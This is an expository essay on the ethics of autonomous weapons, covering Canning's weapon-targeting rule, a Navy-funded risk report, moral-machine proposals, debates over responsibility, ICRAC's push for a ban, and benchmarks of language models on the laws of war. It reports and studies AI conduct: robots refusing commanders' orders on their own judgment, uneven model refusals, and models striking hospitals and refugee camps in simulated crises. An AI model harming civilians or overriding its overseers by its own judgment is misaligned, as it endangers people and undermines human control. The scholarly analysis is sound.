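| Weapon | In service, according to Canning | What it attacks | Is anyone aboard the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | 1983 to about 1992 | Ships, found by their radar signals and by the missile's own radar | Yes |
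| CAPTOR mine | 1979 to 2000 | Submarines, with a homing torpedo | Yes |
| Aegis warship system in "Auto-Special" mode | Since 1973 | Threats from the air | In an aircraft, but not in a missile |
| Phalanx ship's gun | Since 1980 | Missiles and aircraft at short range | In an aircraft, but not in a missile |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Since 1984 | Threats from the air, especially missiles | In an aircraft, but not in a missile |

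Speed was the usual reason for leaving humans out. A missile traveling at five times the speed of sound covers about a mile every second, and a Patriot battery may detect it fifty miles away, long before anyone could see it. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis can, without human help, detect a threat, fire, check whether it has destroyed the target, and fire again if necessary.

The list shows that the American military had accepted weapons that choose their own targets, but not that it accepted them because they attack objects rather than people. A CAPTOR torpedo that sinks a submarine may kill everyone inside. A better explanation may be that these weapons mostly work where civilians are rare and targets are distinctive. Civilians seldom travel by submarine, and hardly anything civilian flies like an incoming missile. Military targets are harder to distinguish on the surface of the sea, and Canning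 himself asked how a machine would tell a cruise ship from a warship. Telling fighters from civilians is harder still in a village where ordinary households own rifles.

Canning also noted that most countries had given up anti-personnel mines, while anti-tank mines caused much less controversy. He thought this showed the importance of not targeting the archer, but his explanation for the difference changed. In 2006 he said the essential problem with anti-personnel mines was that they stay deadly for decades after a war. In 2010, Canning and Dabringer said that these mines were illegal because they could not distinguish a soldier from a child, whereas anti-tank mines were legal because they targeted things.

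Neither explanation separates the two kinds of mine very well. An anti-tank mine can also outlast a war, and one triggered by a heavy weight can go off under a loaded bus as well as a tank. It endangers fewer civilians largely because a person on foot usually isn't heavy enough to set it off. This supports limiting what can trigger a weapon, but it is a weak precedent for a robot that shoots at rifles, since someone is usually holding the rifle.

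### The robot that saws rifles

Canning proposed changing the robot's weapon as well as its target. He liked to describe a "dream machine" that walks up to an enemy soldier, takes his rifle, saws it in half with a diamond-tipped blade, hands back the halves and tells him to have a nice day. A human soldier who tried this would probably die, but an army can accept losing a robot.

In the 2006 plan, the robot would search for weapons with radar, infrared and other sensors, because Canning did not expect any single sensor to be enough. It would use a long-range loudspeaker to warn an armed enemy that it was about to attack his weapon. If he kept hold of it, the robot might drive him away with Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully. It would then destroy the abandoned weapon with a gun, a missile or a directed-energy weapon. For attacks on people, such as enemy commanders, an operator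 would turn down the robot's autonomy with a control that Canning called "Dial-a-Level" and take over the decision to fire.

Canning hoped this would do more than save money. He argued that needless destruction could prolong a war and make a lasting peace harder to secure, and that television had made voters less willing to accept such destruction. His examples included the bombing of German cities in the Second World War and the American protests over Vietnam. A force that disarmed its enemies would be responsible for fewer deaths when the fighting stopped.

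The plan still relied on a threat to kill any enemy who kept using his weapon instead of abandoning it. If someone fired at the robot, Canning wanted it to "kill the source", because the attacker had already shown hostile intent. When the source is a rifle, the shooter is right behind it. *Robot Rules of War*, a 2007 article on Military.com, gave the example of an insurgent carrying an AK-47. The robot is allowed to destroy the rifle, and if the man dies too, his death counts as collateral damage.

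This reasoning resembles the doctrine of double effect. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an action with both a good and a bad result if it meets four conditions:

- The action is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good result.
- The bad result is not the means of achieving the good one.
- The good result is important enough to justify the bad one.

A pilot who bombs an arms factory knowing that the blast will kill some people next door may meet these conditions. The conditions rule out bombing those neighbours to frighten the factory's workers, because the neighbours' deaths would then be the means.

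The sawing robot easily satisfies the doctrine, since it need not hurt anyone. A missile fired at a rifle in somebody's hands fits it much less well. The missile cannot blow up the rifle without blowing up the man, so the two targets differ only in description, even if its defenders could say that they wanted only to destroy the rifle and that the man's death did nothing to help. Arkin pointed out that a robot aiming at the bow may still kill the archer. Canning agreed that people might die, but called this a secondary consequence of attacking the weapon. Walzer's stricter version of the doctrine, which Arkin had adopted, would at least require the robot to give its warning and try the safer methods first, even if that meant losing the robot.

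If the man is an enemy soldier, the law doesn't require any of this reasoning, because an attacker may usually aim at him directly. The reasoning matters most when he turns out to be a civilian. Asaro's Afghan householder, who comes outside with his gun because he has heard shooting, is holding the kind of object the robot is built to target. Canning's own chart of valid targets allowed attacks only on military objectives, and a family's rifle isn't one just because it is a rifle. The robot would therefore have to work out who was holding the gun and why, which is the judgment the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. If the sawing robot made a mistake, the householder would lose his gun. The same mistake by a robot with a missile would probably kill him, so most of the rule's moral appeal depends on the robot using a saw.

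### Weapons with people inside

Tanks and warships raise a different problem, because their crews cannot abandon them as easily as weapons they carry. Canning and Dabringer distinguished between an enemy who carries his bow and one who rides it. When the enemy rides his weapon, they argued, the robot may not need to destroy the whole vehicle and kill the crew. It could achieve a "mobility kill" by disabling a ship's engine or steering, or a "mission kill" by making a hole in a tank's gun barrel.

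These attacks require great precision against a target that may be moving and shooting. The surviving crew may also repair the damage, so a commander will often prefer to sink the ship, which the rule does not forbid. Canning and Dabringer noted that the crew were lawful targets anyway and accepted a limited number of deaths among them. A robot could therefore sink a warship with hundreds of sailors aboard without human approval, but would need approval to shoot one rifleman. This distinction makes some sense as a way to avoid mistakes, since warships are easier to recognise than insurgents, but little sense as a principle that machines should not decide to kill people.

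Even recognition can fail, as the two Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 show. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. Both crew members died. On 2 April, another battery mistook an American F-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

Patriot's designers did not intend it to target people, so it complied with Canning's rule on both occasions. The rule limits what a machine is meant to attack, but three airmen died because the batteries fired at missiles that did not exist. It also does not help distinguish friends from enemies, since allies have weapons too. Canning cited Patriot as a precedent in 2006 and 2010 without discussing the shoot-downs either time.

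Others have since made roughly the same distinction. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy allowed supervised weapons to defend ships and bases automatically but not to select people as targets, and the Red Cross has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A rule about objects appeals to lawmakers because engineers and inspectors can at least check what a weapon is built to recognise. Lawmakers would still need separate limits on where the weapon operates and what kind of force it uses.

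### A report on what could go wrong

In *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), Lin, Bekey and Abney of California Polytechnic State University surveyed the ethics and risks of armed robots for the Office of Naval Research, which funds the Navy's science. They did not propose a single rule. They thanked Canning, Arkin, Sharkey and Sparrow, among others, for helpful discussions, and wrote that they wanted to guide research responsibly, not hold it back.

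Lin and colleagues began with a "presumptive case" for military robots, reasons to use them unless there were stronger reasons against it. Robots could search caves, clear bombs and enter streets full of snipers without risking soldiers' lives. They could process information faster than people, keep working without sleep and each do the work of several soldiers. Lin and colleagues also shared Arkin's hope that robots would commit fewer crimes than soldiers and deter soldiers from committing them.

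The evidence for these benefits was uneven. News organisations reported that more than 5,000 American robots in Iraq and Afghanistan had dealt with 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. That is good evidence for bomb-disposal robots, but not much evidence for letting a robot choose whom to shoot. The report relied on Arkin's reasoning and the same Army surveys to support the claim of better conduct in battle, and it adopted his standard of outdoing human soldiers.

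Lin and colleagues also saw risks in using the robots. Responsibility could be unclear and wars easier to start, an enemy might capture or hack the robots, and soldiers might trust each other less with a robot reporting everything they did. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2009), a shorter paper based on the same work, gave examples of machines that had already failed. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous South African cannon malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers on its own side and wounding fourteen. According to early reports from Iraq in 2008, armed ground robots called SWORDS had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without an order. Later reports denied this but confirmed malfunctions in testing before the robots were deployed.

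Political deadlines made the risks worse. In 2000, Congress called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues feared that the hurry would lead to poor design. They were also surprised that the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 never used the word "ethics". Appealing to the Navy's own interests as well as to morality, they compared the situation to genetically modified food, where companies had waited for the public to react and then faced a backlash that slowed the whole field.

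### Programming ethics, and disobeying orders

The report compared two main ways of making robots behave ethically, drawing on earlier work by its advisers Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach. In a top-down approach, engineers give the robot rules or a moral theory to apply. In a bottom-up approach, the robot develops suitable behaviour through experience.

Even a few simple rules can conflict in situations that their writers did not foresee, as Isaac Asimov showed in his stories about robots bound by three laws. Learning might help a robot with new situations, but it brings the unpredictability that Veruggio had warned about. Lin and colleagues observed that if designers could predict what a robot would learn, they would simply program that behaviour. Large programs are unpredictable even without learning, because teams write millions of lines of code and nobody knows all of it.

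Lin and colleagues therefore favoured investigating a hybrid of the two approaches. Until someone could build one, they thought it might be enough to program robots to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or to behave ethically in the situations where armies planned to use them, though they warned that this was harder than it sounded. Canning's rule is a very simple case of the top-down approach, in which the designer settles the moral question in advance and the robot only has to recognise objects. The example of the Afghan householder suggests why a single short rule may not be enough.

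A robot that follows the law may also have to disobey its commander. Lin and colleagues imagined an officer who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls. Its rules require it to limit civilian deaths, so it refuses. The robot may have better information than the officer, but the order seems legitimate. Armies depend on obedience, and letting robots refuse orders could give human soldiers more grounds to refuse too.

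The report raised this problem without settling it. Arkin had a definite answer, since his governor blocks the attack unless two people override it. But the example favors the robot because the robot's sensors are right. If it had mistaken furniture for children, its refusal might have left soldiers outside the house exposed to fire. An army would need to know how often each kind of error happened before it could sensibly decide whether to trust the robot or the humans.

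### How much risk is acceptable?

Lin and colleagues offered five considerations for deciding whether a robot is safe enough to use: whether people consent to the risk, whether they understand what they are consenting to, which population the risk affects, how serious and probable the harm is, and who decides what is acceptable.

These considerations can lead to different answers for different people. A soldier who works beside an armed robot has accepted some danger by enlisting, but he has not given informed consent if nobody told him about a fault found in testing. People in a nearby village have not consented at all. A rare fault that makes the gun fire wildly may matter more than a common one that stops the wheels. The framework has no formula for combining these considerations into a verdict, so the choice of judge is especially important. A commander whose troops the robot protects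 has reasons to accept a risk that falls mainly on the villagers.

Canning wanted a limited kind of autonomy that military lawyers would approve, so that the Navy could use many armed robots without paying an operator for each. Lin and colleagues wanted limits so that the military would find the hazards before they killed people and turned the public against the technology. An engineer can build to Canning's rule, but a machine that satisfies it may still be dangerous. The questions in Lin and colleagues' report are more likely to expose the danger, but they include no rule for what an engineer should build or when an official should say no.

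The difference is clear in how they treated failure. Canning worried that an enemy might trick a robot into killing the wrong people and that political support would disappear almost immediately. He proposed that robots record their sensor data before and during every attack, like the video cameras in police cars, so that the military would have evidence of the enemy's guilt. The same recording could show that the robot had made a mistake without being tricked, but Canning did not say who would see it in that case. Lin and colleagues considered who might be responsible, from the manufacturer to the field commander, but they left the military to decide how many such mistakes to tolerate before withdrawing the robot.

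## Developers who wanted machines to make moral judgments

Roger Gay and Ben Goertzel wanted machines to think for themselves because building such machines was their work, and weapons were only one possible use. Arkin, by contrast, wanted autonomous robots so that fewer civilians would die, and Canning wanted them partly because operators were expensive. Gay, an engineer, co-founded iRobis, a Swedish company that developed learning software for robots. He told Dabringer that research on moral machines would help AI in general, since people use the same mind for moral questions as for all others. Goertzel, an American researcher, was trying to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and reason about as many subjects as a person can. Both men thought machines could become more ethical as they became more capable, provided their builders worked on both ethics and capability.

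### Autonomy without ethical sensitivity

In their book *Moral Machines*, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach compare machines on two scales. One is autonomy, how much a machine does without human oversight. The other is ethical sensitivity, how well it can detect the morally important features of a situation and act on them.

A machine with few options in a closed setting needs only what Allen and Wallach called operational morality. Its designers foresee the situations it will meet and decide in advance what it should do. For example, they might design a factory robot to stop whenever someone opens its cage. A machine with more freedom will meet situations that nobody foresaw, so it needs functional morality, which is some ability of its own to weigh the relevant facts. That ability may still fall well short of an adult human's moral agency.

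Problems arise when machines' autonomy grows faster than their ethical sensitivity, and Allen told Dabringer that this was already happening. Machines were working in more open settings with less supervision, while only a few research projects dealt with ethical sensitivity. He thought a front-line soldier might well like the idea of sending a robot into a cave with permission to kill anything that moved. The robot would need considerable autonomy to find its way and aim, but almost no ethical sensitivity. If a family had taken shelter in the cave, the robot would kill them while working as designed, and better aim would make it more dangerous.

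Sensitivity can also grow without autonomy. Asaro's version of the governor, which warns a human operator, would do this.

Allen did not expect rules alone to give machines the sensitivity they lacked. Applying a rule can require more information than any machine could gather and process, a problem he and Wallach called a "computational black hole". People cope because they have acquired habits of reacting acceptably, and they examine their reactions afterwards to do better next time. Allen wanted machines to combine habit and reflection similarly. In war, somebody may die before a robot can reflect on its reaction, so it would have to do much of this learning in simulation.

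### A robot brings a Coke

Gay's software, Brainstorm, practised in simulation. It used genetic programming, a technique that imitates evolution, which his colleague Peter Nordin had worked on for decades. The computer creates a population of programs, runs them and scores the results. It keeps the best programs, combines parts of them into new ones, makes a few random changes and repeats the process. In Nordin's earlier research at a Swedish university, a four-legged robot broke a leg and learned to walk on the other three.

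Engineers control this process through the fitness function, which scores each program. Gay thought they could use it for ethics too, by specifying good and bad outcomes and letting the robot evolve its own way of reaching the good ones. He concluded that genetic programming had no practical limit because it can produce any program a computer can run. This does not follow, because the right program may take too long to find, and evolution favours whatever the fitness function rewards. To evolve a robot that respects proportionality, an engineer would first have to score how proportionate its actions were, which Sharkey thought nobody could do objectively.

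Gay believed that a robot with more autonomy needed stronger checks on its decisions. He designed a layered control scheme, High Level Logic, modelled on a human organisation. A software "executive" sets goals and assigns them to "managers", which make plans and approve or reject each action. The managers can consult "experts", programs with specialised knowledge, on questions such as whether an action would violate the Geneva Conventions. A human commander can change the executive's orders and then let the robot carry them out alone.

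The executive would also have information about its robot's abilities, including whether its ethical abilities were good enough for a particular order. If they were not, it would refuse the order and immediately tell the commanders to decide again. Arkin's governor stops an attack that breaks a rule, whereas Gay's executive could refuse a whole mission because the robot was not competent to judge it. That would deal with the order to clear the cave, as long as somebody had measured the robot's competence correctly.

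iRobis had planned to combine the scheme with Brainstorm, but its engineers used a Microsoft robotics kit and parts of Nordin's design instead. Gay built a prototype in 2007 and ran it only with a very simple simulated robot. In 2010 he was preparing to release a version as open-source software.

Gay separately proposed a way to measure competence. An open project would put the Geneva Conventions into a machine-readable form that developers could use both for robots that followed rules and for robots that learned. Developers would use the same text to write shared tests for each role and level of autonomy, and would compare robots with humans. Armies would give a robot only the jobs whose tests it had passed. Gay offered this as an alternative to banning the weapons, and he wondered whether the United Nations might one day use robots that passed the tests for dangerous peacekeeping missions.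 He acknowledged that the tests would keep bad robots out of war only in countries that accepted the standards.

From the parts of the Conventions he knew, Gay thought they would be fairly simple to encode. Asaro's doubts about writing the law into software apply here too, and a shared encoding would spread one team's interpretation to every robot that used it. Gay thought it would be harder for a robot to recognise the situation, such as telling a green uniform from green civilian clothes, or a man about to fight from one who is surrendering. Good tests would at least expose such failures before a robot went to war. Arkin's group later proposed a similar idea, its readiness levels.

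iRobis managed one small experiment in robot ethics, at the end of a larger project and without funding of its own. In Barcelona, its team put learning software on a humanoid robot called REEM-B. The robot learned to recognise a can of Coke, that Coke relieves thirst, and that a thirsty person is happy to receive one. It then made its own rules for pleasing the person. The team had planned to follow this with an ethical choice, in which the robot could either hand over the Coke or see to its own need for electrical power, but time ran out.

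The experiment showed that a robot can learn how its actions affect a person from simple signals of good and bad outcomes, without a programmer writing the rules. It fell far short of making the case for optimism "extremely clear and concrete", as Gay thought it did, because nobody's interests conflicted and pleasing a person is different from acting well. A weapon that learned to please its commander would be dangerous if the commander wanted a village destroyed. The team never reached the choice between a person's thirst and a robot's battery, and even that would have been unlike the hard choices in war, which are between people's lives.

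### The fighter pilot's objection

In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots*, Goertzel (2009) described a talk he gave to an audience that was perhaps half uniformed officers. He told them that machines would eventually be smarter than humans and, if people built them correctly, more ethical, even by human standards.

Like Allen, Goertzel did not expect rules alone to achieve this. He thought people had several kinds of ethics, corresponding to different kinds of memory. Declarative memory holds facts and explicit rules. Episodic memory holds experiences, such as the time a driver speeding towards a checkpoint turned out to be taking his wife to hospital. Goertzel wanted a machine to use both, together with empathy, so that each could make up for the others' weaknesses.

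A fighter pilot at the meeting told Goertzel that pilots must memorise hundreds of rules of engagement before a flight, and that the rules often change for political reasons. Nobody can recall them all in the air, so pilots rely on intuition to combine and interpret them. He concluded that an AI could not make the right judgments.

Goertzel thought an AI could do better than a pilot by remembering every rule, applying it quickly and adding judgment drawn from experience. He was right about memory, since software can easily avoid forgetting rules. But he assumed the AI would have judgment, which the pilot thought machines lacked. Goertzel's own experience partly supported the pilot. He had once worked on a military simulation in which the soldiers followed doctrine. They did not act much like real soldiers, who departed from doctrine when the situation called for it, so a better memory for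 doctrine would not have made them more realistic.

Goertzel did not object to killer robots in principle. He reasoned that if people may kill in extreme circumstances, they may also build robots that do so, and he thought a ban would be unenforceable. Yet he admitted that he did not have "a great gut feeling about superintelligent battlebots". He could imagine them helping to bring about a peaceful future, but also many other outcomes. He hoped that he and other researchers would create a benevolent general intelligence before smart weapons became widespread.

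His optimism depended on people building the machines correctly. Some in the audience feared that other countries would pull ahead if the United States held back, and that pressure makes careful work less likely.

### Who answers for the machine

Mark Waser, another AI researcher, thought the debate had confused two kinds of autonomy. His one-page abstract from 2013, *The "Bright Green Line" of Responsibility*, opens with an imaginary police force whose smart rifles will not shoot unarmed people. At first, the police shoot far fewer hostages. Then the most successful officers find that the best tactic is to fire at everything that moves and let the rifle select the targets. The rifle now determines who lives and who dies, although nobody has given it more autonomy. The officers become more reckless but get better results than before, which also bears on Asaro's question about whether such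 a gun improves its owner.

Waser asked whether such a rifle decides anything or only runs an algorithm that a responsible person has approved. He used "operational" autonomy for tools that act without intentions, and "volitional" autonomy for beings that have their own goals. People remain responsible for a tool, however deadly it is. But he thought a tool could become dangerous well before it had goals, if it could learn deeply or program itself and its workings were not fully transparent. In his view, nobody could reliably predict such a machine, and people should probably treat an advanced one like a wild animal or a young child. In the distant future, machines might become dependable enough to take responsibility themselves.

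By this standard, Gay's approach looks risky for weapons. Brainstorm wrote its own programs, and Allen acknowledged that it is often unclear why a complex learning system produced a particular result. Gay relied on engineers to test each robot before selling it. A robot that keeps learning after those tests is not quite the one they tested, but Gay made continued learning optional, so an army could leave it off.

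The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected to treating robots as moral agents. She argued that people own robots and determine their goals, directly or through their design, so responsibility must stay with people. Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, made a related argument in 2009, criticising Asimov's first law for making the robot responsible for safety. Their version forbids people to deploy a robot unless they and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards. They wanted robots to have some autonomy but to hand control back to people smoothly, because clumsy handovers contribute to accidents.

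Murphy and Woods also had an answer to Sparrow's doubt about blaming people for what they could not foresee. Designers cannot predict every disturbance, but they know disturbances will happen, so they cannot excuse a fragile design by calling an accident unpredictable. This argument is convincing for a lost radio link but less so for a robot that learns a rule nobody had imagined, unless the mistake was to deploy such a robot.

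Allen took seriously the worry that calling machines "agents" would help people evade responsibility. He suggested that the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" might instead remind users not to overestimate the machine, though he had no evidence that it did. His stronger reply was that machines were already making harmful choices without direct oversight, and most had no means of taking the harm into account.

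Gay wanted robots to make moral judgments, but thought courts should regard them as machines and hold the manufacturer or operator liable. A manufacturer could be at fault for leaving out ethical safeguards. His position is therefore compatible with most of what Bryson wanted. Governments have also kept responsibility with people, at least formally. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the members of the UN convention on conventional weapons have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command.

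### Language models and the laws of war

Neither Gay's shared tests nor a machine with the broad knowledge Goertzel had in mind existed in 2010. Researchers have since begun to test large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and which armed forces are considering as planning aids. The results depend heavily on the task. One example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was tested in three of the studies.

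In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight language models 322 requests that would openly violate the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them and GPT-4o more than 98 per cent, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). The models were more likely to comply when requests used technical language or asked for computer code.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics to 21 models, and GPT-4o shared the top score of about 95 per cent. One question described an attack that would probably kill fifteen civilians for a significant military gain. The correct answer was that the attack could proceed only if the harm was not excessive and the attackers took feasible precautions. A model can pick that answer without being able to judge whether fifteen deaths would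 be excessive, as a commander must.

GPT-4o did much worse when it chose targets itself. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran ninety simulated crises, thirty with each of three models. In each crisis, one model controlled six imaginary countries over fourteen turns, choosing from thirty actions that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The actions included strikes on five civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp. GPT-4o struck at least one of these targets in about a third of its runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 in a sixth and Meta's Llama 3.1 in two-thirds. The models also tended to choose strikes with higher expected civilian deaths as a crisis went on.

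Such strikes were a small share of the models' choices. A run could contain 252 actions, at three per country per turn, and even Llama averaged only about 3.5 strikes on civilian targets. The menu also offered the hospital as a target, which a real planning system would not have to do. Still, a model that could recite the rule and refuse to help others break it did not reliably follow it while pursuing a country's interests. It lacked the ethical sensitivity that Allen and Wallach thought an autonomous machine would need.

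*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model played a tactical commander and drafted a plan. Three language models marked the plans using checklists that experts in military law had based on principles such as proportionality.

| Model | Legal limits respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
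| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent. Models that identified more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues concluded that most violations occurred because the model failed to identify a limit. Letting models reason before they answered raised compliance by about four percentage points on average. Refusals were a poor indicator of legal judgment, since the three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

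The three models at the bottom of the table are small enough to run on a laptop. They often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B to run on weaker hardware, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. This is a problem for Arkin's argument from radio jamming, because a robot that has lost its link must rely on the model it carries, and so may be least able to apply the law when nobody can supervise it.

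The three models that marked the plans were also among those tested, so they may have been biased towards their own answers. Li and colleagues compared five models' legal verdicts with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. The models agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time with the checklists and 71 per cent without them. This gives some support to Gay's idea of putting the law into a form that machines can use, although here lawyers had to interpret it first. Models have trouble with open-ended legal reasoning in human rights law too. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) reported overall scores between 34 and 58 per cent.

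Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Neither they nor Drinkall gave army officers the same scenarios, so there is no way to tell whether 92 per cent is better or worse than a tired officer would score. Their results therefore leave open Arkin's claim that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

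## The robot arms control committee and the case for prohibition

In September 2009, Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow met in Sheffield, one of them by electronic link. They had read one another's papers and found they shared many worries about armed robots. Afterwards they founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recalled in *Armed military robots* (2013) that autonomous weapons had been appearing in American military plans since the early 2000s, but that governments had not begun to discuss them with each other.

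In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called for a discussion, not yet a treaty. They proposed discussing a ban on autonomous weapons, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The other topics mostly concerned machines that a person fires: limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled robots, bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and on robot weapons in space, and the danger that robots would make it easier to start a war.

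The idea of a ban was older than the committee. In 1988, the year the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the future physicist Mark Gubrud was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, working on arms control for nanotechnology. Gubrud recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that one of his first ideas was to forbid machines to decide to kill. He expected most people to agree with that rule, so he thought it might be a good place to stop an arms race. When he suggested it, people mostly stared, and military people angrily denied that anyone would consider letting a machine decide. In a 2004 article, he and Altmann wrote that "autonomous 'killer robots' should be prohibited".

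Gubrud brought a draft statement to ICRAC's first workshop, in Berlin in autumn 2010. The participants passed a version of it by majority vote, and 21 people signed, including Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Armin Krishnan. Some participants could not sign because of where they worked, and others disagreed about the ethics or the strategy. The signatories declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force. They wanted a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons and restrict the number, range, payload and endurance of remotely controlled ones. They would allow some exceptions where automation had long been customary or protected people from immediate threats, presumably including ships' guns that shoot down missiles. They rejected the argument that robots must be free to use force to defend themselves.

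A writer for The Register (2010), a British technology site, mocked the meeting and said nobody serious had paid Sharkey any attention. But Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions and later ran the organisation Article 36, had already taken an interest. He discussed the committee's concerns with other campaigners. Human Rights Watch got in touch in February 2012. That October the three organisations met IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash in New York, and they agreed to campaign together for a treaty. Human Rights Watch published its report *Losing Humanity* in November, and the coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the British Parliament on 23 April 2013.

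Governments held their first UN meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the committee had achieved the first part of its mission. Two months later the committee adopted a new mission, which Sauer (2014) published on its website as *ICRAC's new mission statement*. The members now demanded a binding treaty against developing, testing, producing or using autonomous weapons "in all circumstances".

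### Who should stand trial?

Human Rights Watch took a central part of its moral case from an article that Sparrow had published two years before the Sheffield meeting. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a pilotless aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. It has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom a court should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

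1. A war can be just only if someone is fairly answerable for the deaths in it.
2. The programmer is not answerable for what such a weapon does.
3. The commander who sent it is not answerable either.
4. Nor is the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to send the weapon to war.

Sparrow had several reasons for requiring that someone be answerable. Killing an enemy without anyone taking responsibility treats him like vermin. His relatives deserve to know who killed him and why. If courts could not identify war criminals, they could not prosecute them, and armies would behave worse. Sparrow accepted that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objected to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable. He thought this was part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

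If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army accepts that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they would an artillery officer whose shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow rejected this comparison because a shell does not choose its target. If a weapon really chooses, the commander's orders influence its choice but do not determine it, and the commander may go to prison for a decision he did not control.

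To hold the machine responsible, people would have to be able to punish it. They could switch it off or damage it, but Sparrow thought this would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that people took seriously, so that they would owe it an apology if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would still sacrifice a person.

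Sparrow did not expect a human in the loop to solve the problem for long. Like Arkin, he pointed to the speed of combat and the jamming of radio links. He also expected that once one country had weapons that needed no human approval, every other country would have a strong reason to follow. Even a pilot who approves each shot may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft, and if the computer is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

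### A fair share of the risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) used Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to attack the claim about commanders. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller had no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is likewise responsible for the crash. It is negligent to give a dangerous job to anyone who is not quite competent to do it, and they thought the same was true of a robot.

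This argument is convincing, but it makes someone responsible only because the decision to use the robot was wrong. If sending a nearly autonomous robot to war is like arming a child, nobody should do it, as Sparrow concluded. Simpson and Müller's defence of autonomous weapons therefore applies to simpler machines, which cannot change the goals their programmers set.

Simpson and Müller compared these machines to bridges. An engineer has to build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which they called its tolerance level. If a bridge meets that standard and a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. In the same way, it might be permissible to use a robot that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants. The civilian's death would be a tragedy, but nobody would be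 to blame for it.

People who cross a bridge accept a small risk and get something in return. Civilians in a war have not agreed to the risk from military robots, so Simpson and Müller had to show that it would be fair to them. They adapted an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
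|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before to make everyone else safer. Under G, half the population faces no risk and the other half faces half its former risk. H would be fairer than G, but it may not be available. Simpson and Müller argued that replacing soldiers with robots could resemble G, because the soldiers would no longer be in danger and enemy civilians would be in less danger than before.

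They called the civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human force *r*<sub>1</sub> and their risk from a force with robots *r*<sub>2</sub>. An army may use the robots only if

$$r_2 < r_1$$

and only if *r*<sub>2</sub> is as low as technology allows. Simpson and Müller thought some weapons could meet these conditions, such as robots that hunt tanks and artillery in a defined area. They wanted governments to test and license the weapons instead of banning them.

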